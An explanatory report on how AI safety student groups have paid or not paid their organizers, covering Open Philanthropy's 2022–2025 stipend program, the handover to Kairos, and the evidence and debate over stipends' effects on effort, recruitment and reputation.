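# Paid and volunteer organizers in AI safety student groups

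## AI safety student groups and who has paid their organizers

AI safety student groups are university clubs for students who want to understand the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and, in many cases, to make a career of reducing them. Some groups work on technical problems, such as getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend, while others study policy, security or the welfare of AI systems. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a write-up of discussions about how to run such groups, describes growth from almost none to about 70 within a few years. Kairos, the nonprofit that now funds most of them, put the number at nearly 100 in late 2025. Many groups began inside student groups for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time.

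Students run most campus societies without pay. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, began paying many of the students who ran AI safety and effective altruism (EA) groups. By 2025 it had stopped paying undergraduates, though AI safety groups could still get money for food, rooms and retreats. Much of the public argument over the payments took place on the EA Forum, an online discussion board, and concerned EA groups. AI safety groups drew on the same program, but findings about one kind of group may not hold for the other.

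### A term's work

Groups usually begin a term by recruiting. At Stanford, Gabriel Mukobi helped start an AI safety group in the summer of 2022. That September, Mukobi emailed student mailing lists and promised free boba tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction, according to *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post report reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News. The email advertised a student-led seminar that counted for course credit. By mid-2023, 100 students had completed the group's introductory and intermediate discussions. Other groups offer a similar introductory program, a reading group for newcomers that lasts several weeks. They often call it a fellowship, although participants usually aren't paid. This causes some confusion because funders also call their grants to organizers fellowships.

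Beyond the reading groups, activities vary with the budget and the organizers' interests. Organizers can select speaker events, socials with pizza, conference trips, workshops, publicity and computing power for technical projects on Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant* form. Some groups also teach machine learning and help members find jobs at AI startups or safety nonprofits.

Organizers do more than handle logistics. Bergal and Zabel, the two Open Philanthropy grantmakers who introduced the 2022 program, described students who must learn hard topics well enough to lead discussions with very bright peers. These students also mentor some of those peers, manage others, run large events and resolve interpersonal problems, usually without a full-time manager and while finishing a degree. Founders face additional demands. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a Kairos-funded effort to start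 groups at universities without one, lists having to speak in public and become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone, among the deterrents to founding a group.

Organizers' hours vary widely. In Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Groups Survey 2020*, the median organizer of an EA group reported working 10 hours a month. Organizers with grants could work several times as much. Open Philanthropy told applicants that most of its grants went to people, largely students, working 15 hours a week or less, and 15 hours a week is about 65 hours a month.

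### Unpaid students, stipends and full-time staff

Groups have staffed this work in three ways. In the oldest arrangement, the students are unpaid, though a funder or the university may still cover group expenses such as meals, venues, retreats and printing. In the second, a student personally receives a grant, called a part-time stipend, for time spent on the group. In the third, a nonprofit employs, or a funder supports, full-time staff who are not students to run one group or help several.

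Within one group, an unpaid undergraduate president may work beside a graduate student on a stipend, and both may rely on a nonprofit's staff, as the Harvard and MIT groups do on the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. The term "full-time" can mislead, because Open Philanthropy's early pay scale had a full-time rate for undergraduates that the funder used mainly to calculate part-time stipends.

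### Why funders care

Bergal and Zabel justified the 2022 program with survey data on how people had come to do the work Open Philanthropy most wanted done, mostly work on the long-term future. Respondents divided credit for their career paths among EA organizations, writings and other sources connected with the movement. They gave EA groups 6–7% of the credit, and between two thirds and three quarters of that share went to student groups, or roughly 4–5% of the total.

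The figures very likely come from a survey of about 200 people that Rose, also of Open Philanthropy, ran in late 2020. Rose's team asked about a list of 34 influences by name, so an even split of credit would have given each about 3%, compared with the 4–5% share here. In a later installment, Open Philanthropy reported that when respondents named in their own words the few things that had affected them most, they mentioned EA groups more often than any other item on the list.

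The survey has major limits as evidence about AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy invited people it already thought promising, so the answers are mostly success stories and contain little about students whom a group put off. Rose thought most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018, when only a few AI safety groups existed. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44–53% of the credit given to groups, depending on how the analysts weighted respondents. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they praised, so part of the benefit to them came from organizing rather than attending.

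These numbers measure the value of groups, not the effect of paying their organizers. A very valuable group might run just as well on volunteers. Zabel offered a guess about the effect of pay, supposing that a raise from $20 to $35 an hour for an organizer would make a group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than median. Zabel was "pretty confident" that this would be worth the money, leaving aside risks such as attracting the wrong people. For one organizer working 10 hours a week over 30 weeks, the raise costs $4,500 a year, so the assumption implies about $90,000 for each additional very strong group, and more if several organizers get the raise. Whether pay has an effect of that size was unknown, and Zabel called the program an experiment worth trying for a few years.

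### Open Philanthropy's program, 2022 to 2025

Before 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA student groups, ran a similar funding program. Open Philanthropy replaced it with the University Group Organizer Fellowship, later renamed the University Organizer Fellowship. Bergal explained that the new program would accept applications from groups at any university in the world, and from groups on AI safety, forecasting, rationality and other subjects as well as EA groups. Open Philanthropy would provide only money and leave mentoring and retreats to others. By August 2022, it had directly evaluated 78 organizers and offered funding to 47 (60%).

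The program became best known for its early pay scale. Open Philanthropy first quoted annual full-time rates, which it pro-rated for part-time organizers. It later quoted part-time stipends by the hour, at rates in place by around the end of 2024. The table gives the US figures and also converts the early ones to hourly rates, assuming a 2,000-hour working year.

| Organizer | Early rate | Early rate per hour | Later rate |
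| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undergraduate, part-time | $45,000–80,000 a year, pro-rated | $22.50–40 | $21–27 an hour |
| Other, part-time | $60,000–95,000 a year, pro-rated | $30–47.50 | $25–32 an hour |
| Full-time | $45,000–80,000 a year (undergraduates); $60,000–95,000 (others) | as above | $5,500–7,000 a month |

The bottom of the pay range for undergraduates hardly changed, while the top fell by about a third. Full-time organizers did better, with a later baseline of $66,000–84,000 over twelve months, and Open Philanthropy could add up to 25% for work that needed technical expertise. It also gave full-time organizers in the US money for health insurance, $14,050 a year at first and $10,000 later. British rates were lower, at £15–19 an hour for undergraduates on the later scale.

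An undergraduate who organized for 10 hours a week over a 30-week academic year would have received $6,300–8,100 at the later rate and $6,750–12,000 at the early rate. Both amounts are far below the $80,000 a year that the Anchorage Daily News reported undergraduate leaders could receive, which was the top of the range for someone working full-time. The newspaper also reported group expenses of up to $100,000 a year, while Open Philanthropy described them as "commonly ranging from $2,000 to $40,000."

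Open Philanthropy set each stipend in advance, based on the hours an organizer expected to work, and generally paid it as a lump sum. Recipients were neither employees nor contractors. They could spend up to a tenth of those hours on their own learning, such as reading machine learning papers. Group leaders could also request money for helpers working under 10 hours a week. Stipends could easily make up a large part of a group's costs. Three undergraduates on the schedule above would together have received $18,900–24,300 a year, about as much as a mid-sized expenses budget.

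By April 2024, Open Philanthropy (2024) had recommended about $5.87 million for members of the fellowship. The recipients supported groups in more than 100 places, including EA groups in cities such as Munich and Albuquerque. Open Philanthropy did not publish a breakdown by type of group or between stipends and expenses, so outsiders can't tell from the total how much AI safety organizers received.

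In December 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that it would hand EA groups back to CEA and keep funding AI safety groups, but no longer fund stipends for their student organizers. It did not expect to make grants for student stipends after summer 2025. It would continue to cover group expenses and support people working full-time on programs for students. Its main stated worry was how the payments looked to other students. Open Philanthropy called the decision difficult, said that stipends provided "meaningful value," and stressed that its opinion of student groups had not changed.

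The original announcement did not distinguish between undergraduates and graduate students, which Bergal's team later called an oversight. On January 21, 2025, the team corrected the announcement to say that graduate organizers of groups outside EA could still receive stipends. The team reasoned that paying graduate students for their time is more common and that, on average, they give up more by organizing.

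### Kairos and Pathfinder

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed the fellowship and handed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos, which had until then mentored organizers through a smaller program. Open Philanthropy made the change because, it said, organizers benefit from active support, which it had chosen not to provide in 2022.

Kairos combined funding and mentoring in one program, Pathfinder. A new group starts with $500, and its organizers then draft a longer-term budget with help from a mentor who has run a group before. Kairos promised funding at about the level groups had received under the old program. Open Philanthropy had paid grants for group expenses into organizers' bank accounts, whereas Pathfinder gives most groups a card with a spending cap through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that acts as their legal sponsor. Organizers who have already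 been through the program and want only money can apply for Kairos' Pathfinder Support Grants.

Pathfinder still offers stipends, but only to graduate students. An undergraduate president can get a mentor and a budget but no pay. Kairos at first spoke of "select" graduate organizers. For the spring 2026 round, Topaz wrote that graduate students could apply for a stipend, and Ogar (2026), in *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students*, gave the same terms for the fall round, which closed on July 28. On the spring form for support grants, Kairos asked how many graduate students would spend at least 15 hours a week on the group itself, excluding research. That suggests it has fairly heavy time commitments in mind, although it has not published a 15-hour requirement or a pay scale.

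Kairos has far more money now than when it took over. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). It plans to fund regional organizers who would each serve several groups, but did not mention bringing back stipends for undergraduates.

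## What stipends change: hours, effort and who applies

Whether Open Philanthropy was right to stop paying undergraduates depends partly on what the stipends achieved. The first argument for stipends is that many students hold jobs during term, and a stipend lets them give those hours to a student group instead. In a comment on Banerjee's *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), the leader of CEA's university groups team described working a few part-time jobs in college and credited a stipend with freeing time to run an EA group. In their last semester, they no longer needed the money and turned it down.

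Pay may also make organizers take the work more seriously, since someone who has accepted several thousand dollars has an obligation to a funder as well as to friends. But stipends came as lump sums, so organizers earned nothing extra for working another evening. If stipends made people with no other job work harder, they probably did so out of a sense of duty.

Supporters also hoped that pay would attract able people who had other offers. Bergal and Zabel thought strong organizers could often find projects with more prestige and job security. They had heard many anecdotes of promising people put off by low pay, some of whom went on to do things that Open Philanthropy valued less.

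### What organizers reported

Open Philanthropy surveyed the organizers it had funded. According to Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, stipends had on average "substantively" increased organizers' motivation, hours and self-rated effectiveness, though the effect "was not enormous." Some could not have organized at all without the money. Rose did not report separate results for EA and AI safety groups.

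This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it is thin. Rose's announcement contains no figures, not even the number of respondents. The organizers reported on themselves to the funder that paid them, and had to guess what they would have done without the money. Rose described no comparison with unpaid organizers. These problems probably inflate the result, since few people will tell a funder that its money made no difference. Still, the same organizers told Open Philanthropy that stipends often looked bad on campus, so they weren't simply flattering the funder.

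The average also doesn't show how the effect was spread across organizers. Suppose ten organizers on stipends each work 10 hours a week, and without stipends two would quit and eight would carry on as before. The stipends raise the total from 80 hours to 100, which would fit Rose's description. At $24 an hour, the middle of Open Philanthropy's later range for US undergraduates, the funder pays $2,400 a week for 20 additional hours, or $120 for each. If it could identify the two quitters in advance and pay only them, each additional hour would cost $24. If all ten had doubled their hours because of the money, each additional hour would cost $48. David T, a commenter on Rose's announcement, made the general point that paid organizers can do more than volunteers without being a better use of money.

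Two organizers of EA groups gave opposite accounts in 2023 of how pay had affected them. Banerjee, who had recently resigned as president of Columbia's group, called the pay "outrageous" and said it had not made the role feel any more serious. Banerjee suspected that the same was true of others, and that most EA organizers came from wealthy families and so were not held back by money. Another organizer replied in the comments that organizing had felt like a distraction from more important things before the funding. After the funding came, this organizer stopped feeling guilty and "(at least) doubled" the time spent on the club.

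Both accounts may be accurate. Banerjee's claim about wealth would explain only part of the difference, and it is an impression from Columbia and from talking to organizers at other selective US universities. The organizer who doubled their hours did not mention giving up a job. For them, pay seems to have made the club feel like a legitimate use of time, and a funder that looked only at financial need would have missed this effect.

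Critics of stipends often point out that volunteers run nearly every other club on campus. Volunteers run some EA groups too. An organizer at the University of Waterloo in Canada wrote that nobody there was paid and that grant money went to expenses such as catering, marketing and prizes, including for a hackathon on AI governance. But the Waterloo group was small and did not run an introductory program. The organizer who had doubled their hours argued that most volunteer clubs are casual, while groups with serious goals often pay someone, and gave environmental clubs and larger Christian groups on their own campus as examples.

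Volunteers can clearly run a student group, but it is less clear whether they would run as many weekly discussions, retreats and research projects as paid organizers would. Comparing paid with unpaid groups wouldn't settle this, because keen organizers are more likely to apply for money and Open Philanthropy tried to fund the strongest applicants.

### The price of a better group

Zabel's argument for raising pay from $20 to $35 an hour was more about quality than hours. If the raise increases a group's chance of being very strong by the supposed 5 percentage points, each additional very strong group costs about $90,000 when one organizer works 10 hours a week. Most grantees worked no more than 15 hours a week. At 15 hours, the raise costs $15 × 15 × 30 = $6,750 over a 30-week year, or $135,000 per additional very strong group.

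The table shows how that price changes with the number of organizers and the size of the effect on the group as a whole.

| Organizers who get the raise | 10-point effect | 5-point effect | 2-point effect | 1-point effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | $67,500 | $135,000 | $337,500 | $675,000 |
| Three | $202,500 | $405,000 | $1,012,500 | $2,025,000 |

Whether $405,000 is too much depends on what a very strong group produces. Zabel thought a median group might have less than half as many strong members. If a very strong group produced three more such people a year than a median one, each additional person would cost $135,000 with three organizers and $45,000 with one. Open Philanthropy valued such people very highly but did not publish its estimates, which Zabel said contained sensitive information.

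The weak part of the calculation is the 5 percentage points. Zabel noted that groups varied a lot in their success, even among top universities, and inferred that moderate differences between organizers could matter greatly. That may be right, but it doesn't show that paying another $15 an hour gets better organizers. The calculation also concerns a raise, whereas Open Philanthropy later had to choose between a stipend and none. At $24 an hour, a stipend for the same 450 hours costs $10,800, so it would have to add 8 percentage points to match Zabel's $135,000 per strong group.

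### Who applies

Higher pay brings in more applicants, but some of them may be a poor fit. A former Columbia student, writing about EA groups in the comments on Banerjee's post, argued that the further a stipend rises above the usual wage for a campus job, the more it attracts people who want the money and don't care about the club. Economists call this adverse selection. Firms face it too, but they can review performance and dismiss people, which student clubs mostly can't do. The gap between stipends and campus wages could be large. Another commenter recalled that campus jobs at Haverford College paid $9–10 an hour, less than half of Open Philanthropy's later rates.

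Zabel had a similar worry in 2022. Open Philanthropy was happy in principle to fund people with mercenary motives if they did good work. But it had limited capacity for vetting and found the results of organizing hard to measure, so it had to rely on organizers sharing its goals. Zabel thought such organizers were less likely to leave abruptly for a better offer or quietly turn the group to another purpose.

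Defenders of stipends answered that funders screen applicants. One commenter said that Columbia's group did not hand out salaries or advertise paid posts. Organizers who worked enough hours applied to the funder individually and were interviewed. Someone who only wanted money would have had to get heavily involved in the club first, which the commenter thought possible but unlikely. Bergal's criteria included "genuinely caring about the group," and Open Philanthropy turned applicants away.

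Screening only works if applicants can't easily fake their answers. A former organizer of another EA group felt sure they could get money from CEA by falsely claiming to prioritize AI safety, but refused to do so. AI safety groups have a similar problem, because everyone who applies to run one will say that AI safety matters. Another commenter worried that sincere applicants might talk themselves into whatever view seemed to attract funding.

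### Evidence from field experiments

No one appears to have randomized pay for student organizers, but economists' experiments on similar work suggest that the amount of pay, how recruiters advertise it and how they choose among applicants all matter.

*Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found that small payments can backfire. In one experiment, detailed in their 1998 working paper, Israeli high-school students collected donations door to door in pairs. The researchers gave all of them a talk about the importance of the cause, then offered 30 pairs nothing, 30 pairs 1% of what they collected and 30 pairs 10%. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, against 154 for pairs on 1% and 219 for pairs on 10%. Nine pairs on 1% collected nothing, compared with three unpaid pairs. The difference between no pay and 1% was only weakly significant (p ≈ 0.10), and the difference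 between no pay and 10% was not significant.

The researchers also asked 25 students to bet on which pairs would collect more, and 19 chose the pairs on 1%, even though that choice cost them part of their winnings. So people's intuitions about pay and effort can be badly wrong, which is a reason to be careful with guesses from both funders and critics.

The result applies only partly to organizers' stipends. The researchers assigned students to conditions, so the experiment couldn't show whether pay changes who applies. A 1% commission came to about 1.5 shekels per pair, a token amount, while those stipends ran to thousands of dollars. Gneezy and Rustichini also reviewed earlier psychology experiments in which fixed payments, unlike payments for performance, did not reduce people's interest in a task. A lump-sum stipend looks more like a fixed payment. The experiment is a better argument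 against very small stipends than against stipends in general.

Raising pay that is already adequate may not achieve much either. Gneezy and List raised more money for their research center by paying the market wage than by offering workers higher pay as a gift. This is some evidence that Zabel's proposed raise would get little extra effort from existing organizers, though Zabel also hoped the raise would attract better ones.

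The closest evidence on who applies comes from a study in Uganda, *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019). BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women as health promoters, who visit households, give health advice and sell products. The job took about 15 hours a week, as organizing often does. Recruiters showed each of 4,863 women a leaflet with one of three descriptions of monthly earnings: at least $2, up to $9 or up to $59 (J-PAL's summary, *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*).

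The highest figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But it discouraged women who had previously volunteered in health, apparently because it made the job look more like a business and less like a service. Women who had seen the lowest figure performed better, and after two years those who had seen the highest were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit. Part of that gap may come from disappointment, since many recruits who were told they could earn up to $59 would have earned less than they expected.

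Deserranno's explanation depends on applicants not knowing what the job involves. Most candidates to run an existing AI safety group have attended its meetings and know what organizers do, so they have less need to infer it from the pay. The finding applies more to people a funder hopes to recruit from outside existing groups, such as founders at universities without one.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports a more encouraging result from Zambia. The government was hiring community health workers in 48 districts. Recruitment posters stressed career prospects in half of the districts and service to the community in the other half. Neither poster stated the pay. All recruits then received the same training and the same information about careers, so later differences in performance should reflect who had applied.

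The career posters attracted applicants who were more talented but less prosocial on average, much as the adverse selection argument predicts. This difference did not appear among the most talented applicants. Ashraf and colleagues reason that very able people have good alternatives, so those who still apply probably care about the work. Hiring panels favored talent, so they chose from this group. Recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits, held twice as many community meetings and were no more likely to leave. The share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%.

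The reasoning applies best where students have other well-paid options. A computer science student at Stanford can probably earn more than $27 an hour elsewhere, so a stipend at that rate is a poor reason to run an AI safety group. It's a better reason at a university where every other student job pays far less. The Zambian posts were also government jobs with a career ladder, and the experiment varied how prominently careers were advertised, not how much the jobs paid. In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi did vary salaries, for public jobs in Mexico. Ashraf and colleagues summarize that study as finding that higher salaries attracted better-qualified applicants with no loss of prosocial motivation.

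These studies disagree less than they seem to. In both Uganda and Zambia, material rewards made the average applicant less public-spirited, but the Zambian panels removed the problem by picking the most able candidates. Open Philanthropy was not very selective, accepting 60% of the first organizers it evaluated, but many of its applicants had presumably already volunteered for a group. Adverse selection was therefore probably a modest problem for stipends in established groups, and a larger one wherever a funder advertised pay to strangers and accepted most applicants.

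### Changing stipends instead of ending them

Several people proposed keeping stipends in a different form. Banerjee wanted to reserve them for students in financial need. Failing that, Banerjee suggested cutting pay to something like $15 an hour if Open Philanthropy's survey showed that it was somewhat helpful, and abolishing it if it had little or no effect. By that rule, the results Rose later described favored cutting pay over abolishing it. Rose did not discuss lower or need-based stipends for undergraduates in the announcement, and David T wondered whether Open Philanthropy had considered them. Even $15 an hour would be well above the token payments that backfired in Israel.

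Jason, another commenter on the announcement, sketched how a need-based stipend might work at US universities. An organizer could qualify by receiving need-based financial aid, having a low expected family contribution on the federal aid form, or giving up a paid student job. The funder would cap the hourly rate at what students at that university typically earn. This would direct money to the people who most plausibly couldn't organize without it, and the cap would make the stipend less appealing to anyone who merely wanted a well-paid job.

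CEA took a simpler approach with its own stipends for EA organizers. The leader of its university groups team wrote in 2023 that need was hard to track, so CEA had made stipends opt-in instead of automatic. It also held back part of the money until the end of the semester to check that organizers had done what it required. Opting in relies on honesty, because a student who wants the money can ask for it as easily as one who needs it. Withholding part of the pay provides some of the performance review that clubs lack, though it is easier to check that a reading group met than whether it was good. Withholding also delays money that a poorer student may need for rent.

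Jason argued that organizing had become a common way to build a résumé for competitive jobs in EA, and that unpaid posts favor people whose families can support them. The same concern applies to AI safety groups, where running a group can lead to research programs and jobs. If Banerjee was right that most EA organizers were already well off, stipends hadn't solved this problem at the groups Banerjee knew. But ending stipends altogether makes it harder for less well-off students to become organizers, and under Kairos' current rules an undergraduate who needs a wage must still earn it outside the group.

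## How pay affects a group's reputation and its recruiting

Stipends also affect students who never receive one. Someone thinking of joining a club may trust it less if they learn its president is paid, and a president who depends on a funder may gradually shift their teaching toward what the funder wants to hear. Open Philanthropy stopped paying undergraduates because of concerns about reputation. It didn't mention the effect on teaching in its announcement, but several people who had been through EA groups worried about that effect.

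### What other students thought

According to Rose, the organizers who told Open Philanthropy that stipends had raised their hours and motivation also often found that people on campus viewed stipends "mildly to moderately negatively," or were themselves reluctant to mention stipends because of how it might look. Rose again gave no figures and no breakdown by type of group.

Organizers may fear disapproval that other students don't feel, and an organizer who keeps quiet about a stipend never learns what other students would have thought of it. Open Philanthropy surveyed organizers, not the students they were trying to recruit, so it could have overestimated how much students disapprove of paid organizers. It could also have underestimated this by missing students who were put off and left without explaining why.

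A few outsiders reacted in the comments on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. One reader, who had not known about the stipends, called them "kind of insane and counter to the spirit of altruism." The former Columbia student who raised adverse selection wrote that high pay, along with the club's other spending, "basically destroys the club's credibility." A commenter familiar with British student clubs said they would have thought much less of EA if they had found that a freshers' week stall was run by a paid organizer. All three comments were about EA groups, not AI safety groups, and people who comment on a critical post aren't typical freshmen.

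Rose explained the decision with a phrase common in the movement, "spending weirdness points wisely." The idea is that people will tolerate only so much strangeness from a group, so it shouldn't use up their patience on minor things. Organizers already have to explain unconventional ideas about AI or altruism, and a stipend gives them one more thing to defend. Rose cited an older post by George Rosenfeld, who had found that defending spending decisions took up much of his first conversations about EA. Rose granted that EA spending had since fallen a lot.

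Free dinners and retreats can look odd too, but Rose thought their benefits justified it. Members also share in them. In the comments on Lizka's *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (2023), Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy gave an example of a typical US group's annual budget: about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for a retreat, or $7,500 in total. One undergraduate working 10 hours a week for 30 weeks at $24 an hour would receive $7,200. Members might well question a president's stipend that costs about as much as everything else the group does.

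Rose would still pay graduate students because people are more used to it and because graduate students' time is more valuable. Only the first reason concerns reputation. The second also applies to an undergraduate who turns down a good job to organize, but Rose's rule is based on averages.

The decision changed Open Philanthropy's approach. In 2022, Zabel wrote that the organization would rather explain its unconventional choices than avoid good ones "out of fear of social censure," and thought this had worked fairly well so far.

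### The dispute over looking frugal

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, objected within hours of Rose's announcement. He argued that if stipends were good value, dropping them to look frugal would waste money, because a funder would have to spend more elsewhere to do the same amount of good. He also argued that organizers, who could once have defended stipends as cost-effective, would now have to say that the club's own principles favored paying them but the funder gave in because people found it weird. He expected groups to lose more respect over this in the long run than they had over the stipends.

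Zach Stein-Perlman called the argument circular. Open Philanthropy tries to maximize expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability, and those outcomes include damage to a group's reputation. If Open Philanthropy overestimated that damage, it made an ordinary mistake without betraying a principle.

Habryka replied that the same reasoning could excuse misstating one's principles whenever doing so had good results. EA groups were trying to explain cost-effectiveness to the same people Open Philanthropy feared alienating. Habryka thought that implying these people wouldn't have understood was a bad way to start a relationship with them.

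David T doubted that the extra hours had made stipends good value. He added that an organizer's main job is to attract people to altruism, and that a paid organizer is less convincing about it. Another commenter, JWS, suggested reading Habryka's side of the exchange in light of a wider conflict between Lightcone and Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. That conflict may partly explain why the exchange was heated, but it has no bearing on who was right.

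Stein-Perlman and David T seem right that a funder paying for recruitment should consider reputation, but stipends may still have helped recruiting on balance. Suppose stipends increase a group's hours by a quarter, as in the earlier example of ten organizers, and recruits rise in proportion. The group then loses recruits overall only if pay makes students more than 20% less likely to join, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If one student in four hears about the stipend, those students would have to be more than 80% less likely to join. Mild or moderate disapproval probably wouldn't have that large an effect. The conclusion would change if the news spread widely, or if the students who minded most were the ones the group most wanted. Even a net gain in recruits wouldn't show that the stipends were worth their cost.

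Habryka's point about honesty holds in a narrower form. The new policy doesn't require anyone to mislead newcomers, because Open Philanthropy published its reasons and an organizer can truthfully say that undergraduates seldom get paid for running clubs. Hiding a stipend from fellow members is a more serious problem, and some organizers were apparently tempted to do that. Ending stipends prevents this, but telling members about them would too. Nobody has tested Habryka's prediction about long-run respect.

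### Whether AI safety groups could pay with less embarrassment

Zabel argued in 2022 that an AI safety group could pay organizers well and surprise people less than an EA group would, because people associate AI safety with the highly paid tech sector and such a group doesn't implicitly claim to be the best use of money. These differences would also weaken two of the later objections. A student who comes to learn about AI research hasn't necessarily been drawn in by an appeal to altruism, and the group doesn't have to reconcile its pay with a doctrine of cost-effectiveness.

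The national press put less emphasis on the distinction. The 2023 story in the Anchorage Daily News was mainly about Stanford's AI safety group, but it described wealthy philanthropists recruiting "an army of elite college students" and presented stipends of up to $80,000, the top full-time rate, as one of the attractions. In the comments on Lizka's post, Gertler pointed out that less than 5% of the nearly half a billion dollars mentioned in the article, or under $25 million, had gone to student activities. EA Forum readers disagreed about the story's tone. Nathan Young thought it was "pretty supportive," while Jeff Kaufman put it about 40% of the way from unsupportive to supportive.

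Campus coverage could be more favorable. In March 2023, Nyandoro's *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team* described the group's research and reading groups in the student newspaper, the Harvard Crimson. The article didn't mention pay or funders, so it doesn't test Banerjee's prediction that Columbia's campus paper would publish a "take-down article" if it discovered the EA group's stipends.

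Zabel also wrote before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, disgracing its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of EA's largest donors. AI safety groups have since had trouble distancing themselves from EA. At Stanford, Mukobi left EA out of an email advertising the group's seminar, but the Anchorage Daily News made the connection anyway. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called public distrust of AI manufactured, citing research that traced much of the money behind AI safety organizations to a few EA donors. Sacks was attacking the whole field, not campus clubs in particular. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, also treated AI risk as EA's leading cause.

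Zabel's argument may still hold for a student at a club fair, who probably knows little about any of this. No survey has compared reactions to the two kinds of groups. Open Philanthropy didn't rely on the argument when it ended undergraduate stipends for both kinds in 2024. Kairos kept the same rule, even though it funds only AI safety groups.

### How unusual paid club leaders are

Rose wrote that undergraduates in other fields seldom received stipends for part-time organizing. Banerjee wrote that all other students ran their clubs as volunteers. Commenters on Banerjee's post offered counterexamples, but most of these involve a different kind of job. One commenter recalled that Australian student unions pay their leaders around 20,000 to 30,000 dollars a year. British unions employ student officers full-time. Both the Australian leaders and the British officers run the union rather than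 a club, and the British officers either take a year off or have just graduated. Universities pay chaplains to mentor students, but chaplains are trained professionals. The animal rights organization PETA pays students modest sums to arrange protests, which is different from paying a club president.

The environmental and Christian groups that one organizer mentioned are closer comparisons to AI safety groups. So is the environmental committee at Haverford College, the only paid club a former student there could remember, which worked with several college offices and had its own donor. Paid undergraduate leaders seem to be rare, and leaders paid as much as Open Philanthropy's stipends provided were rarer still.

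Volunteers can also run demanding technical clubs. *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* describes ML @ Berkeley, a machine learning group whose 50 members work 15 hours a week. Nobody gets paid, including the organizers, and the club accepts only about 7% of applicants. Its projects often become published papers, so members have a strong career reason to do the work. But Berkeley has unusually many ambitious computer science students, and a new group at a smaller university can't count on the same prestige.

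Companies now support student leaders too. OpenAI's *Student Collective* offers undergraduate "Campus Leads" funding, training and tools to teach other students to use its products, with four workshops a semester. The funding may cover events rather than wages, so the program is a precedent for outside money in an AI club but not necessarily for stipends.

### How newcomers came to favor AI safety

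People often group Banerjee's complaints about recruiting and pay together because both appeared in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. Three months after getting involved with Columbia's EA group, Banerjee flew to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat. Almost everyone there said AI safety was the most important cause. Banerjee went home agreeing and didn't start to have doubts until several months later.

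By then Banerjee was president and was treating others in a similar way. At the end of one introductory program, Banerjee asked the participants to name the most pressing problem. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety, although neither had a background in AI. Banerjee encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced programs, and did not follow up with the other three.

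Banerjee blamed several things for this pattern:

- At retreats, newcomers heard confident claims for days on end, with no time to check them and little inclination to contradict their hosts.
- People who said they cared about AI safety won approval without having to give reasons, while anyone who disagreed had to explain why.
- The introductory curriculum moved from charities and animals to extinction and AI. Students who liked the later weeks stayed, while others may have concluded that there was no place for them.

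Pay is not on the list. Banerjee objected that stipends were excessive, looked bad and did little for organizers' work. Stipends also can't explain Banerjee's own conversion, because it happened before Banerjee became president.

The story is weak evidence of groupthink. As one commenter pointed out, two out of five is hardly a consensus, and a better test would be whether the two could explain their reasons in their own words. Banerjee also suspected that facilitators mattered less than the post implied, because people who became heavily involved often held similar views already. The organizer at Waterloo had seen none of these problems, but that group had neither stipends nor an introductory program, so we can't tell from its experience which of the two matters.

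### Whether pay biases what organizers believe

The argument that it does came from one of the commenters on Banerjee's post, who was worried about something subtler than fraud. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Stipends influence what organizers do. Anyone who thinks they produce more work already accepts this.
2. Organizers believe that funders would rather pay for promoting AI safety than for presenting many causes evenly.
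3. They therefore give AI safety more emphasis in discussions and recommendations.
4. Promoting a view one doesn't quite hold is uncomfortable, a feeling psychologists call cognitive dissonance. An organizer can relieve it by coming to hold the view, without noticing that money had anything to do with it.
5. Some paid organizers later take full-time jobs in the movement and bring the bias with them.

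Some evidence supports the second step. The former EA organizer mentioned earlier was sure that pretending to care about AI safety would bring in money, and Open Philanthropy paid for the fellowship from its budget for the long-term future. But Bergal had said that EA groups focused mainly on present-day problems could apply too.

I find no such support for the fourth step, and the commenter's further guess that larger stipends make the problem worse is doubtful.

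In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable. Those who got $1 later rated the task more highly, apparently because those paid $20 could tell themselves they had done it for the money. Dissonance might therefore affect an organizer on a small stipend more than one on a large stipend. A simpler worry, which does grow with the stipend, is that people avoid doubts that could cost them their income.

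Funders tried to guard against bias by screening applicants. Bergal listed being "truth-seeking and open-minded" among the most important criteria, and was less keen on ambitious organizers who didn't understand their subject well. The leader of CEA's university groups team wrote that interviewers presented applicants with counterarguments. CEA's most common reason for turning a group down was that its organizers agreed with ideas they didn't really understand. Screening of this kind should catch people who are repeating slogans, but it does less to prevent the bias the commenter had in mind, which would develop after the interview, once organizers were being paid.

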